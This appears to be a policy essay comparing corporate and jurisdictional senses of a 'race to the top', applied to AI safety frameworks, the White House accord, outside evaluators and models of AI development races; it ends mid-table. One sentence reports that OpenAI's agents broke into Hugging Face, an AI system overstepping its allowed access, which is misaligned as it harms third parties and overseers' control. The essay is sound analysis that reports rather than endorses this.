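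Perkins and Neumayer also tested changes within each country between 1993 and 2008, which removes fixed differences between countries and any shock that hit all of them in the same year. The effect of exports remained. Foreign investment in the car industry was associated with stricter rules when they compared countries, but not in the test over time, for which the investment data had many gaps.

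This is good evidence that selling cars to countries with strict standards leads governments to tighten their own rules, but it doesn't show that exporters' lobbying is the reason. As Perkins and Neumayer acknowledge, a government might raise its standards as industrial policy, to make its carmakers more competitive abroad, or follow the example of the countries it trades with. Earlier case studies do show lobbying interests influencing policy. In the 1980s the West German government pressed for stricter car emission limits across the European Community. The public was worried about acid rain, and German carmakers stood to gain an advantage over some of their European rivals because they were already building cars to tougher American standards for export.

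Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, examined 129 countries over twenty years and also attributed the spread of car standards to countries' efforts to stay competitive under pressure from importing countries. But Saikawa and Urpelainen, in *Environmental Standards as a Strategy of International Technology Transfer*, point out that this can't explain why China adopted emission standards, since its local manufacturers couldn't compete in international markets. They think developing countries can use environmental rules to obtain foreign technology. If so, some countries that seem to have traded up did so with little pressure from their own exporters.

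Cars satisfy nearly all the conditions for trading up. They are consumer products, governments test them before sale, and carmakers depend on long production runs. *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) used a broader measure, comparing what US states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994. It found that California played at best a minor role, and that its immediate neighbours did not appear to use it as a guide. Swire would have predicted roughly this, since spending on pollution control largely concerns how factories operate. The success of California's car rules is therefore a poor guide to whether other states will follow it on anything else.

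European environmental rules have mostly become stricter, but trade explains less of this than Vogel's account might suggest. Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, followed 17 environmental rules in 24 mostly European countries from 1970 to 2005. They counted 918 changes, of which 865, or 94%, made the rules stricter. Of the 53 downward changes, 16 resulted from a new method of testing cars for nitrogen oxides and didn't relax the rules in substance. Several others came from eastern European countries that replaced extremely strict limits, which they had never implemented, with realistic ones.

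A country's openness to trade made no measurable difference to how often it tightened its rules, even for products. Countries that scored higher on an index of freedom to trade tended to have stricter product rules, but this relationship weakened after controlling for other influences. EU membership had a clear effect. Holzinger and Sommerer conclude that EU harmonisation and international agreements drove most of the tightening.

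Their measure of openness is crude for this purpose because it records how much a country trades, but not whether the countries it sells to have strict or lax standards. Perkins and Neumayer criticise earlier studies for the same flaw. Competition may also have had an indirect effect through the EU. Holzinger and Sommerer looked at six limits that the EU later made mandatory, and in most cases national governments had already begun to act. For sulphur in gas oil, 3 of the countries had a limit five years before the EU's directive and 8 had one a year before. A common rule then appeals to firms for much the same reason as a cartel, except that governments enforce it, so no firm can cheat by undercutting the others. In the 1980s, a big German car company proposed making catalytic converters standard, provided that all of Europe required them.

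Governments may prefer this political route because other countries have no market incentive to follow. In an essay for Vogel and Kagan's volume, Beth Simmons studied four kinds of financial regulation in which a dominant financial centre acted first. She asked whether other countries had an incentive to copy the rule, and whether the leader suffered if they didn't.

| | Leader suffers if others don't copy | Leader doesn't suffer |
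|---|---|---|
| **Others gain by copying** | Capital requirements for banks | Accounting rules for public share offerings |
| **Others don't gain** | Rules against money laundering | Information sharing between securities regulators |

Other countries adopted the capital and accounting rules because doing so helped them attract capital, which is a race to the top through market forces. They had no such reason to adopt rules against money laundering, and some may have done better without them, so the leading countries used international institutions to pressure them into adopting the rules. On information sharing, countries kept their different practices. If Simmons had measured only whether rules became stricter, money laundering would have looked like another race to the top through market forces.

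### How far the Brussels effect reaches

Bradford makes a larger claim for the EU than Vogel made for California. She argues that market forces alone can turn EU rules into global standards, and that this happens in privacy and competition law as well as for physical products. Her critics mostly accept that the effect exists but question how general it is. Alasdair Young has argued that the EU's influence varies greatly with policy area and market structure. Matti Ylönen objects that accounts of the effect usually show influence flowing only outward from the EU, and leave out the foreign firms and governments that try to shape EU rules before they take effect.

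In 2026 Kai Purnhagen and Justus Wesseler described one way the EU could lose its influence, which they call the Icarus effect. If the EU demands more than access to its market is worth, firms may sell elsewhere, and the EU will then have less market power later. They think the EU's regulation on products linked to deforestation runs this risk, because the EU accounts for a limited and declining share of demand for several of the commodities involved.

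The two-market firm shows how this could happen. If a second production line costs 400, the firm complies everywhere as long as the rule costs less than 4 a unit. Between 4 and 6 it runs two lines, and above 6 it leaves. A government that keeps tightening its rule will therefore lose its influence abroad before it loses the firm, and it may not notice for a while, because the products sold at home still comply.

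### Company law, where "top" means something else

In the American debate about company charters, "top" meant law that suits shareholders. Cary and Winter disagreed about whether shareholders gained from competition between states, but Swire points out that both thought it made company law more lenient. A state could therefore move towards the "top" by repealing restrictions.

To avoid the confusion, Swire uses "race to strictness" or "race to laxity" for the direction in which rules move, and "race to desirability" or "race to undesirability" for whether the change is good. In these terms, Vogel argues only that there is a race to strictness. He takes no general view on whether stricter rules are desirable, since domestic producers may have helped write them to keep out foreign competitors, at the expense of consumers. Anyone who cites the charter literature to show that competition between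 governments raises safety standards has misread it.

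## Telling the two meanings apart in mixed cases

The table below compares the companies' meaning of the phrase, or the corporate sense, with the political economists' meaning, or the jurisdictional sense.

| | Corporate sense | Jurisdictional sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Who moves** | Firms | Governments, often after their exporters have already changed their products |
| **What rises** | A firm's own practice, above the legal minimum | The legal minimum for every firm in the territory |
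| **What pushes them** | A rival's example, or the fear of losing staff, customers or reputation to that rival | Firms' need to sell in a strict market, and lobbying by exporters who already meet its rules |
| **What happens to a laggard** | It may lose business or look irresponsible, but it can go on selling | Its exporters must meet the foreign rule anyway or lose the market |
| **Who can reverse the change** | Each firm, for itself | A legislature, regulator or court |
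| **What would confirm it** | Rivals change after seeing the leader's practice, when no law, government request or outside shock explains the change | Governments whose firms sell more to strict markets tighten their rules more than others, as Perkins and Neumayer found for cars |

### The test

Many events involve both firms and governments, and three questions help to sort them out.

1. Is the adopter a firm or a government?
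2. Would it lose legal access to a market by refusing?
3. Would it have acted if the leader had not?

A case fits the corporate sense if a firm adopted a practice only because another firm had done so first, and could have kept selling legally without it. It fits the jurisdictional sense if a government tightened its rules because another government's rules affected its trade. The question about access is then whether the first government's own firms must meet the other's standard to sell abroad.

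Legal access means permission to sell, which only a government can refuse. Losing customers or good press also hurts a firm, but a race between firms is supposed to work through such losses, so they don't count as losing legal access.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the adopter would have acted anyway, and often it would have done part of what it did. Suppose a developer was going to raise a safeguard from 4 to 6 on a 10-point scale because of a coming law, but raises it to 7 after seeing a rival do so. The rival's example then accounts for one of the three points.

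Six kinds of case come out as follows.

| Case | Adopter | Loses legal access by refusing? | Would have acted without the leader? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm follows EU rules worldwide | Firm | Yes, in the EU | Probably not | Market access, though no second government has moved |
| A firm signs a pledge that governments solicited | Firm | No | Probably not without the government's request | Neither sense |
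| A government copies a firm's policy into law | Government | No | Often unclear | Neither sense |
| A firm lobbies for a law that binds its rivals to what it already does | Government, then the rivals | The rivals would | Probably not, in the rivals' case | Neither sense, in most cases |
| A large customer demands a safety standard from suppliers | Firm | No, only the customer's orders | Depends on where the standard came from | Corporate sense if a supplier's practice inspired it |
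| A firm promises to match a competitor's better safeguard | Firm | No | No, if it acts only because of the promise | Corporate sense, once the firm does it |

### Firms that act because of governments

A firm that follows EU rules worldwide appears to do so voluntarily outside the EU, but it adopted them to keep its access to the European market. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. It belongs under the jurisdictional meaning, but there is no race yet because no other government has tightened its rules.

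If separate versions are cheap, market access can't explain why a firm complies everywhere. Suppose the two-market firm described earlier could run a second line for 10 instead of 400. It would earn 1,690 with two lines and 1,400 by complying everywhere, so complying everywhere would mean giving up 290 a year. Its managers might do that because they care about safety or because they are responding to a rival. AI developers may find separate versions easy or hard to make, depending on the safeguard. One built in during training usually reaches every country along with the model, but developers could switch off a filter on the model's answers country by country. Keeping such a filter on where no law requires it is better evidence of voluntary action than releasing a model with a built-in safeguard there.

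Pledges that governments solicit look more like the corporate sense, since nobody has to sign. In 2023 the White House coordinated voluntary commitments by leading AI companies. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* lists them, including internal and external testing for biological and cyber risks, and explains that the companies intended to follow them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee these measures. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

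All six companies signed on the same day at the same government's request, which makes the government a common cause, meaning an outside pressure that leads several firms to act alike. The signing therefore doesn't show one firm copying another. Market access doesn't explain it either, because none of the six would have lost permission to sell a model by refusing. The government remained a common cause after the ceremony. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials later met the signatories to discuss putting the accord into effect, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

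Rivalry may still have played some part, since a company might sign to avoid being the one missing from the list. A company that held out until its competitors agreed would be evidence of this, but a joint signing can't provide that evidence. The answer about legal access could also change, because the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Firms that move governments

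When a government copies a firm's policy into law, the corporate sense doesn't apply because the adopter is a government. The jurisdictional sense doesn't apply either if legislators simply thought the policy was good. In that case, the government has learned from a firm, which neither literature's "race" describes very well. Anthropic claimed this kind of influence in February 2026, when it wrote that the principles behind voluntary standards, including its own, had "helped to inform" early AI policy. This could well be true even if no rival ever copied Anthropic voluntarily.

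Legislators might also have written something similar without Anthropic. Two months before Anthropic published its policy, the companies that made the 2023 White House commitments had promised to test for dangerous capabilities and disclose their safety procedures. Once a law passes, other developers follow it because they must. If a second government then adopts the same rule because its developers need to meet it abroad anyway, that later step is a race to the top in the jurisdictional sense.

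A firm can also lobby for a law that makes its rivals do what it already does. Anthropic backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei now also wants qualified third parties to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and an agency that can block models that pose unacceptable risks. If Congress passed such a law, rivals would submit to the tests because they could be barred from releasing a model if they refused.

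The lobbying firm gains from such a law for the same reason as the exporter in Vogel's account. But the exporter raised its standard to satisfy a foreign government, whereas Anthropic wrote its own standard. If a developer strengthened its safeguards to comply with EU rules, then lobbied Washington to adopt the same rules, and Washington did so, that would be trading up. Whether the firm lobbied out of concern for the public or for its own profits doesn't affect the classification, because its rivals would be obeying a law either way.

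Such a law may cover more companies than the lobbying firm's main rivals, or only some of those rivals. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act shield smaller developers by tying their provisions to annual revenue of $500 million or more, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them higher compliance burdens.

It also matters whether the law raises standards. A leaked draft of a federal bill, which Anthropic had shared with Congress, would have overridden much state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an instalment of his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the similar Frontier Act, and not clearly better than passing nothing. A law like this might raise the minimum in states that have no rules and lower it in states that have stricter ones.

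### Firms that move other firms

If a large bank buys AI models only from suppliers that meet a certain safety standard, it is offering a private kind of market access. A supplier makes the same calculation as the two-market firm, with the bank's orders in place of sales in the strict country. But a supplier that refuses can still sell to everyone else, and no government will punish it. The same is true when the customer is a government department, as long as the supplier loses only the contract and keeps its permission to sell in the country.

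Whether this is a race between firms depends on where the bank got its standard. If the bank saw a safeguard at one supplier and then demanded it from the others, the corporate sense applies, because one supplier's practice led its rivals to match it, with the pressure coming from the customer. If the bank's own risk staff wrote the standard, no supplier led, and the suppliers were all responding to the bank. If a regulator told banks to buy only models of this kind, the suppliers are responding indirectly to the law.

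By design, a promise to match a competitor's better safeguard comes closest to the corporate meaning. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the matching commitment that Williams and Freund praised, but Anthropic says it will not necessarily delay a model while it catches up. The promise also excludes safeguards that would cost Anthropic much more than its rival, and it has not spread any safeguard until Anthropic adopts one because of it.

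On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν* reported that Sam Altman replied on X the same day that this was an excellent idea and that OpenAI would do the same. This is unusually clear evidence of one firm's practice influencing another, since Altman named the practice, said he liked it and promised to copy it, though no law required him to.

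OpenAI's next step is harder to classify. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six people would work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Researchers interviewed for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this fell far short of Altman's promise. For instance, if an employee who hasn't been pre-approved by OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. One researcher said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

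OpenAI had other reasons to bring in assessors. Its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during the summer, and California sued the company over safety in the same week as the announcement. It had also signed the White House accord and wrote that the assessments supported its commitments under it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* takes this as an admission that political pressure forced the company to act, but OpenAI's statement doesn't go that far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but also that the company cited the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge.

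OpenAI would probably have hired some outside assessors without Anthropic's example, because it had worked with such evaluators for years and had just promised the White House independent assessments. But the accord doesn't require assessors to work inside the company, so Anthropic's example may explain why OpenAI chose that arrangement. It may also explain the employee-like access, which critics say OpenAI has yet to deliver. So the September pledge fits the corporate sense well, while the November programme fits it only in part.

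### What Amodei said at Bletchley

At the 2023 summit, Amodei said he wanted a race to the top in which "both companies and countries build off each others' ideas". On a charitable reading, he meant a single process of shared learning. One company tries out a policy, other companies improve on it, and governments use the best elements of each version to write rules that companies then learn from. He had just said that he did not want Anthropic's policy written literally into law, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect. He was also expressing a hope to an audience that included governments, so it made sense to invite both groups to take part.

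This is a coherent picture, and learning of this kind surely happens. But the sentence covers several causal claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

- A company changes its safeguards because it learned something from another company.
- A company changes its safeguards because it would otherwise look worse than a rival.
- A government writes a rule because a company's policy showed that it was practical.
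- A government writes a rule because another government has one, perhaps at the request of its own exporters.
- A company changes its safeguards because a government now requires it.

Ideas can pass between any of these parties, but competitive pressure can't, since France, for example, doesn't compete with Anthropic for customers. Companies that copy each other out of admiration or worry are in a race to the top in the corporate sense, and governments that respond to trade are in one in the jurisdictional sense. A government that learns from a company is in neither kind of race, and nor is a company that obeys a law. Amodei's sentence would fit equally well if companies had ignored each other and done only what governments told them, as long as the governments had borrowed from a company's policy.

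In the same speech, Amodei credited the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, with first suggesting responsible scaling policies. Other developers could have taken the idea from there, so even a policy that closely resembled Anthropic's would not show that a rival had copied Anthropic.

When Anthropic writes about falling standards, it distinguishes firms from governments. In version 3.4 of its policy, it recommends that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. It also makes promises about matching competitors, partly to avoid a race to the bottom between developers. The two races need different remedies because no promise by Anthropic can stop countries from undercutting each other.

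### Is the difference only verbal?

The two processes differ in what happens when the leader weakens its own policy. As long as a safeguard stays in place, it arguably matters little which process produced it. Both raise standards, and someone the safeguard protects from a biological attack has no reason to care why the company adopted it.

Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund note that many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and worry that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without adopting Anthropic's new transparency measures. They don't claim that any company has done so. But any rival that adopted its policy because of Anthropic's example now has less reason to keep it. In the first two-firm example, too, the reputational penalty worked only while the rival kept its safeguard.

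A company can also retreat quickly. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it hasn't promised any advance notice, and no outsider has a veto. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026, though it described several of the changes as clarifications.

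Promises to match competitors don't remove this weakness. Anthropic's firmest promise, which includes delaying its own models if necessary, applies only if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has highly capable models, or will soon have them, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there were five such competitors, strong evidence about only four would not be enough.

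The leader's retreat changes much less when a law binds its rivals. Anthropic's decision in February did not affect its own or any other company's duties under California law. In the jurisdictional sense, the leader is a government, and if it drops or weakens a rule, other governments that copied the rule keep their versions until they repeal them. But this protection covers only what legislators have written into the law. If a law requires a company to publish a safety framework but lets it choose the thresholds, the company can raise the thresholds and still comply.

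Laws are not always harder to undo than voluntary policies. A federal statute could override several states' laws at once, while each company's policy would stand until that company changed it.

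## What research shows about firms copying each other's standards

Organisations in the same field tend to grow alike, whether or not the practices they share make them more efficient. In a 1983 article, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell called this institutional isomorphism and traced it to coercion, imitation and professional norms. Coercion comes from governments and from other organisations that a firm depends on, such as a large customer. Imitation is common among managers who don't know what works and copy an organisation that seems to be doing well. Professional norms spread because people with similar training bring similar ideas of good practice to each employer.

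Suppose five companies publish similar safety policies within a year. A government may have pressured all five. Four may have copied the first because they weren't sure what such a policy should contain. Or the people who wrote the policies may have known each other for years. We can't tell which of these happened just from the fact that the policies are similar.

Other evidence can help explain why companies' policies are similar. If a government was responsible, companies it never approached should have published their policies later or not at all. If companies copied a rival, their policies will tend to repeat odd features of the original, including its mistakes. If professional norms were responsible, a company's policy should resemble those of the places its staff came from. Imitation of a rival fits the corporate sense of "race to the top", and so do professional norms that spread from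 the first company to adopt a practice, but government pressure does not. It also matters whether the companies changed their conduct, since a company can easily copy a policy without following it.

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the US chemical industry's main trade association, created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered when a careless one had an accident.

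Every CMA member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures but no results. One required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure, and King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check. The CMA's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking an agreement.

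The programme could still have worked if chief executives had shamed laggards in private meetings, members had come to care more about pollution, or the better firms had shown the others how to reduce it. But poor performers could also have joined to hide among the good ones, or members could have filled in the forms without doing the work. King and Lenox studied which had happened.

King and Lenox used the reports on toxic releases that US plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would emit each year. A plant that emitted more than this got a positive score. They averaged the scores of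 each firm's plants, weighted by production, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

Larger firms, better-known firms and firms that specialised in chemicals were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. These firms had the most to lose from damage to the industry's reputation. Firms that polluted more than others in their branch were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

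The comparison with non-members would understate the programme's effect if members also helped outsiders to improve, as the codes on suppliers and customers encouraged. Emissions data are also a poor measure of the accident codes, because accidents are too rare to assess this way. Still, the comparison was necessary because the whole industry was improving, and a study of members alone before and after 1989 would have credited Responsible Care with progress that other firms were making too. Lenox attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

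Public distrust also helps explain why the programme existed. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments see as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control. Chemical companies were therefore responding to the same distrust, so the fact that 130 members had the same codes is not evidence that they copied a leader.

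Responsible Care changed after King and Lenox's study. In 2002 the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The study therefore covers a version without outside checks and doesn't settle how well the later one worked. Andrew King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

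### ISO 14001

In 1996 the International Organization for Standardization released ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it concerns procedures and sets no limits on pollution. But a facility that wants to advertise its compliance can get a certificate from an outside auditor, at some expense. By the end of 2009, more than 220,000 facilities in over 150 countries had been certified.

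Prakash and Potoski's *Racing to the Bottom?* (2006) followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged firms to adopt ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, if firms in their country's major export markets had already done so. Where a country sold its goods therefore mattered as well as how much it sold, and Perkins and Neumayer later found the same for car emission rules.

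This finding connects the two senses of "race to the top". As in trading up, the standard spreads from the export market to the exporter's home country. But no government requires the certificate, and the home government does not need to change any law. An uncertified factory may still sell its goods abroad and loses only the customers who want the certificate, just as the AI supplier loses a bank if it fails to meet the bank's safety standard.

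As with the bank's standard, the corporate sense applies only if one supplier's example shaped what customers wanted, and data on countries can't show whether it did. Delmas and Montiel (2008) add that adopting one voluntary standard might make a firm more or less likely to adopt others. For example, a chemical company that already follows Responsible Care may find ISO 14001 easy to add, or may think it has done enough.

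The effect seems to be narrower in developing countries. Exports spread ISO 14001 there only when they went to countries with high incomes, high levels of education and many certified firms. Exporters to poorer markets had less reason to adopt the standard, because fewer of their customers were likely to ask for it.

Certification seems to change what firms do, at least in the United States. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied nearly 3,700 facilities and found that certified ones complied better with environmental law than they would have without joining. They explain this with club theory, which concerns benefits that members can share and outsiders can't. A certificate can improve the reputation of the facility that holds it, unlike a better reputation for the whole chemical industry, which also benefits companies that did nothing to earn it.

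*Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found that the effect of the voluntary standard ISO 14001 on pollution depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. A voluntary standard that works well in one country may therefore achieve little in another, even if just as many firms adopt it.

### Models of an AI race

A study like King and Lenox's needs hundreds of firms, and there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Several researchers have built mathematical models instead. They can use these to test whether a voluntary commitment would hold under certain assumptions, but not whether real companies meet those assumptions.

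*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers for a large prize. In each round, each developer either takes precautions or skips them. Skipping them saves money and time but risks a disaster that would wipe out the developer's gains. The table shows one developer's approximate payoff per round when the prize is 10,000, a careful developer needs 100 rounds to finish, a careless one is 1.5 times as fast, and the risk of disaster is 60%.

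| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 51 | 1 |
| **Developer is careless** | 61 | 31 |

The developers are in the same trap as the two firms in the first example. In the model, developers tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well. Carelessness spreads because its average payoff against an even mix of rivals is 46, compared with 26 for care. The model assumes the copying that Amodei predicted, and in this case copying makes things worse.

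Suppose a careless developer is *s* times as fast as a careful one and avoids disaster with probability *p*. If the prize is large enough to ignore the smaller costs and benefits, two careful developers do better than two careless ones when *ps* < 1, but carefulness spreads without help only when *ps* < 1/3. With *s* = 1.5, this means that when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, both developers would do better being careful, but carefulness won't spread without help.

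Han and colleagues then let the developers pledge, before the race starts, to take precautions. The pledge takes effect only if both make it, and a rival or an outside institution can slow down a developer that breaks it. If a rival's punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the rival's own speed by 0.3, developers that pledge, keep their word and punish cheats become the most common type over the lower part of the trap. They are hard to exploit because they take no precautions when a rival won't pledge. But if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that pledge and then cheat survive.

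In the model, pledges also work better than penalising every careless developer. When the risk is below 33%, two careless developers do better than two careful ones, so blanket penalties would slow them down needlessly. This follows from the assumption that a disaster destroys only the careless developer's gains. If it also harmed the public, carelessness would be the better outcome in fewer cases, and the argument for penalising developers that never made a pledge would be stronger.

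Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume instead that a catastrophe hurts every firm, whoever causes it. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and the first to succeed gains enormously. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even if they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

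According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm in this model that credibly commits to a slower and safer approach should lead its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. This is close to a race to the top in the corporate sense, but the rivals slow down because they are under less pressure, and need not admire the first firm or fear for their reputations. The result depends on the rivals believing that the first firm won't speed up again. A policy gives them little reason to believe this if the company can rewrite it without advance notice, as Anthropic can.

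Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one company's restraint might achieve, using a model of a race between three labs. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to research that makes AI more capable. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake.

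The main calculation is whether the labs would accept one more month of delay. Let *V* be the reduction in cumulative risk if all *N* labs wait a month, and *r* the cost of getting their money a month later. A rule that binds them all is worth accepting when *V* is at least *r*, because someone still wins the prize. A lab that waits alone removes only *V*/*N* of the risk, and also loses some of its chance at the prize. It therefore waits only if

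*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the right side is about 8.3% a month. This is 33 times the 0.25% that would justify a common rule.

In the baseline case, the labs use 50% of their computing power for this research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. The next table shows what happens if one lab cuts its share and the other two choose their best response.

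| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals slow down, but one lab's restraint achieves only 27% to 30% of what a common rule would. About 4 of the 18 percentage points by which the risk falls come from the rivals' response. If the restrained lab cut its share to 0.06% and its rivals stayed at 50%, the model's formula would give a risk of about 61%. How rivals respond also depends on the size of the prize, and under some assumptions they speed up when one lab makes a small cut.

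Gan applies the model to the White House Accord and concludes that its audits would not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its own speed. The audits might lead labs to devote more computing power to safety. But if every lab raised that share from 5% to 25%, the labs would also speed up, raising research to 75%, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

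The model's assumptions nearly guarantee its conclusion about speed, because an audit in the model can't change a company's reputation or reassure its rivals. Customers don't affect the labs' payoffs either, so the model can't be used to test Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's bet that safer technology makes more money. The 75% and 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. If the baseline risk is 25%, a common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The comparison between one lab's restraint and a common rule is more useful than any of the probabilities.

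### When voluntary standards hold

Firms are more likely to follow a standard when outsiders can see who is complying. According to King and Lenox, Responsible Care could act as a "smoke screen" because outsiders could not tell which members were following it. King says that effective programmes include impartial evaluation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

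Rivals also need to be able to see whether a firm complies. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Either firm can stop its research and keep earning from what it has already built. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and both are very likely to be rational, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Gan reports that Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. A published policy does little to solve this if a company can conceal what its models can do.

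Somebody also has to punish firms that break the standard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the whole industry often suffers when a firm fails to self-regulate, so that firm bears only part of the harm. The US nuclear industry found one way to deal with this. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had twice shared its assessment of a member with the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King similarly finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. If firms keep a voluntary standard because they fear a law, their compliance is weak evidence for a race to the top in the companies' sense.

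Buyers can also enforce a standard if they care about it and can recognise a certificate, as they seem to have done for ISO 14001. They have less reason to do so when the harm falls on strangers, as it would with biological weapons.

Finally, it helps to have few firms, each with a lot at stake. King and Lenox argue that a company as large as Du Pont had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it gained from joining Responsible Care even if others did nothing. In the first two-firm example, a firm to which a safeguard was worth 4 would likewise adopt it at a cost of 3 whatever its rival did. In Gan's model, the risk rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. In the Chicago model, extra resources make a race safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many.

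However, competition authorities may scrutinize a small group of powerful rivals that agree to slow down. Gan notes that the accord's signatories will meet regularly to set standards, which may raise antitrust concerns, and distinguishes agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. Even if the authorities accept this distinction, the firms still need a way to punish a member that breaks its promise, and antitrust law often restricts that too.

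## How AI safety frameworks spread, and why

Eleven companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic's RSP came out in September 2023. The table lists all twelve and the pressure each was under when it published. An adoption counts as "peer influence possible" if the company had not yet promised any government a framework, a "solicited pledge" if it had, and a "legal duty" if a law required it to publish.

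| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic | Pressure at the time | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | UK summit at Bletchley Park six weeks away | First mover |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | UK request, before Bletchley, for its policy on the same subject | Peer influence possible |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | The same UK request; Seoul summit four days away | Peer influence possible |
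| Naver (South Korea) | Mid-2024 | About 10 | Promise made at Seoul | Solicited pledge |
| Magic (US coding start-up) | Mid-2024 | About 10 | No earlier promise; joined the Seoul commitments later | Peer influence possible |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | Promise made at Seoul, due at the Paris summit that month | Solicited pledge |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 17 | The same | Solicited pledge |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 17 | The same | Solicited pledge |
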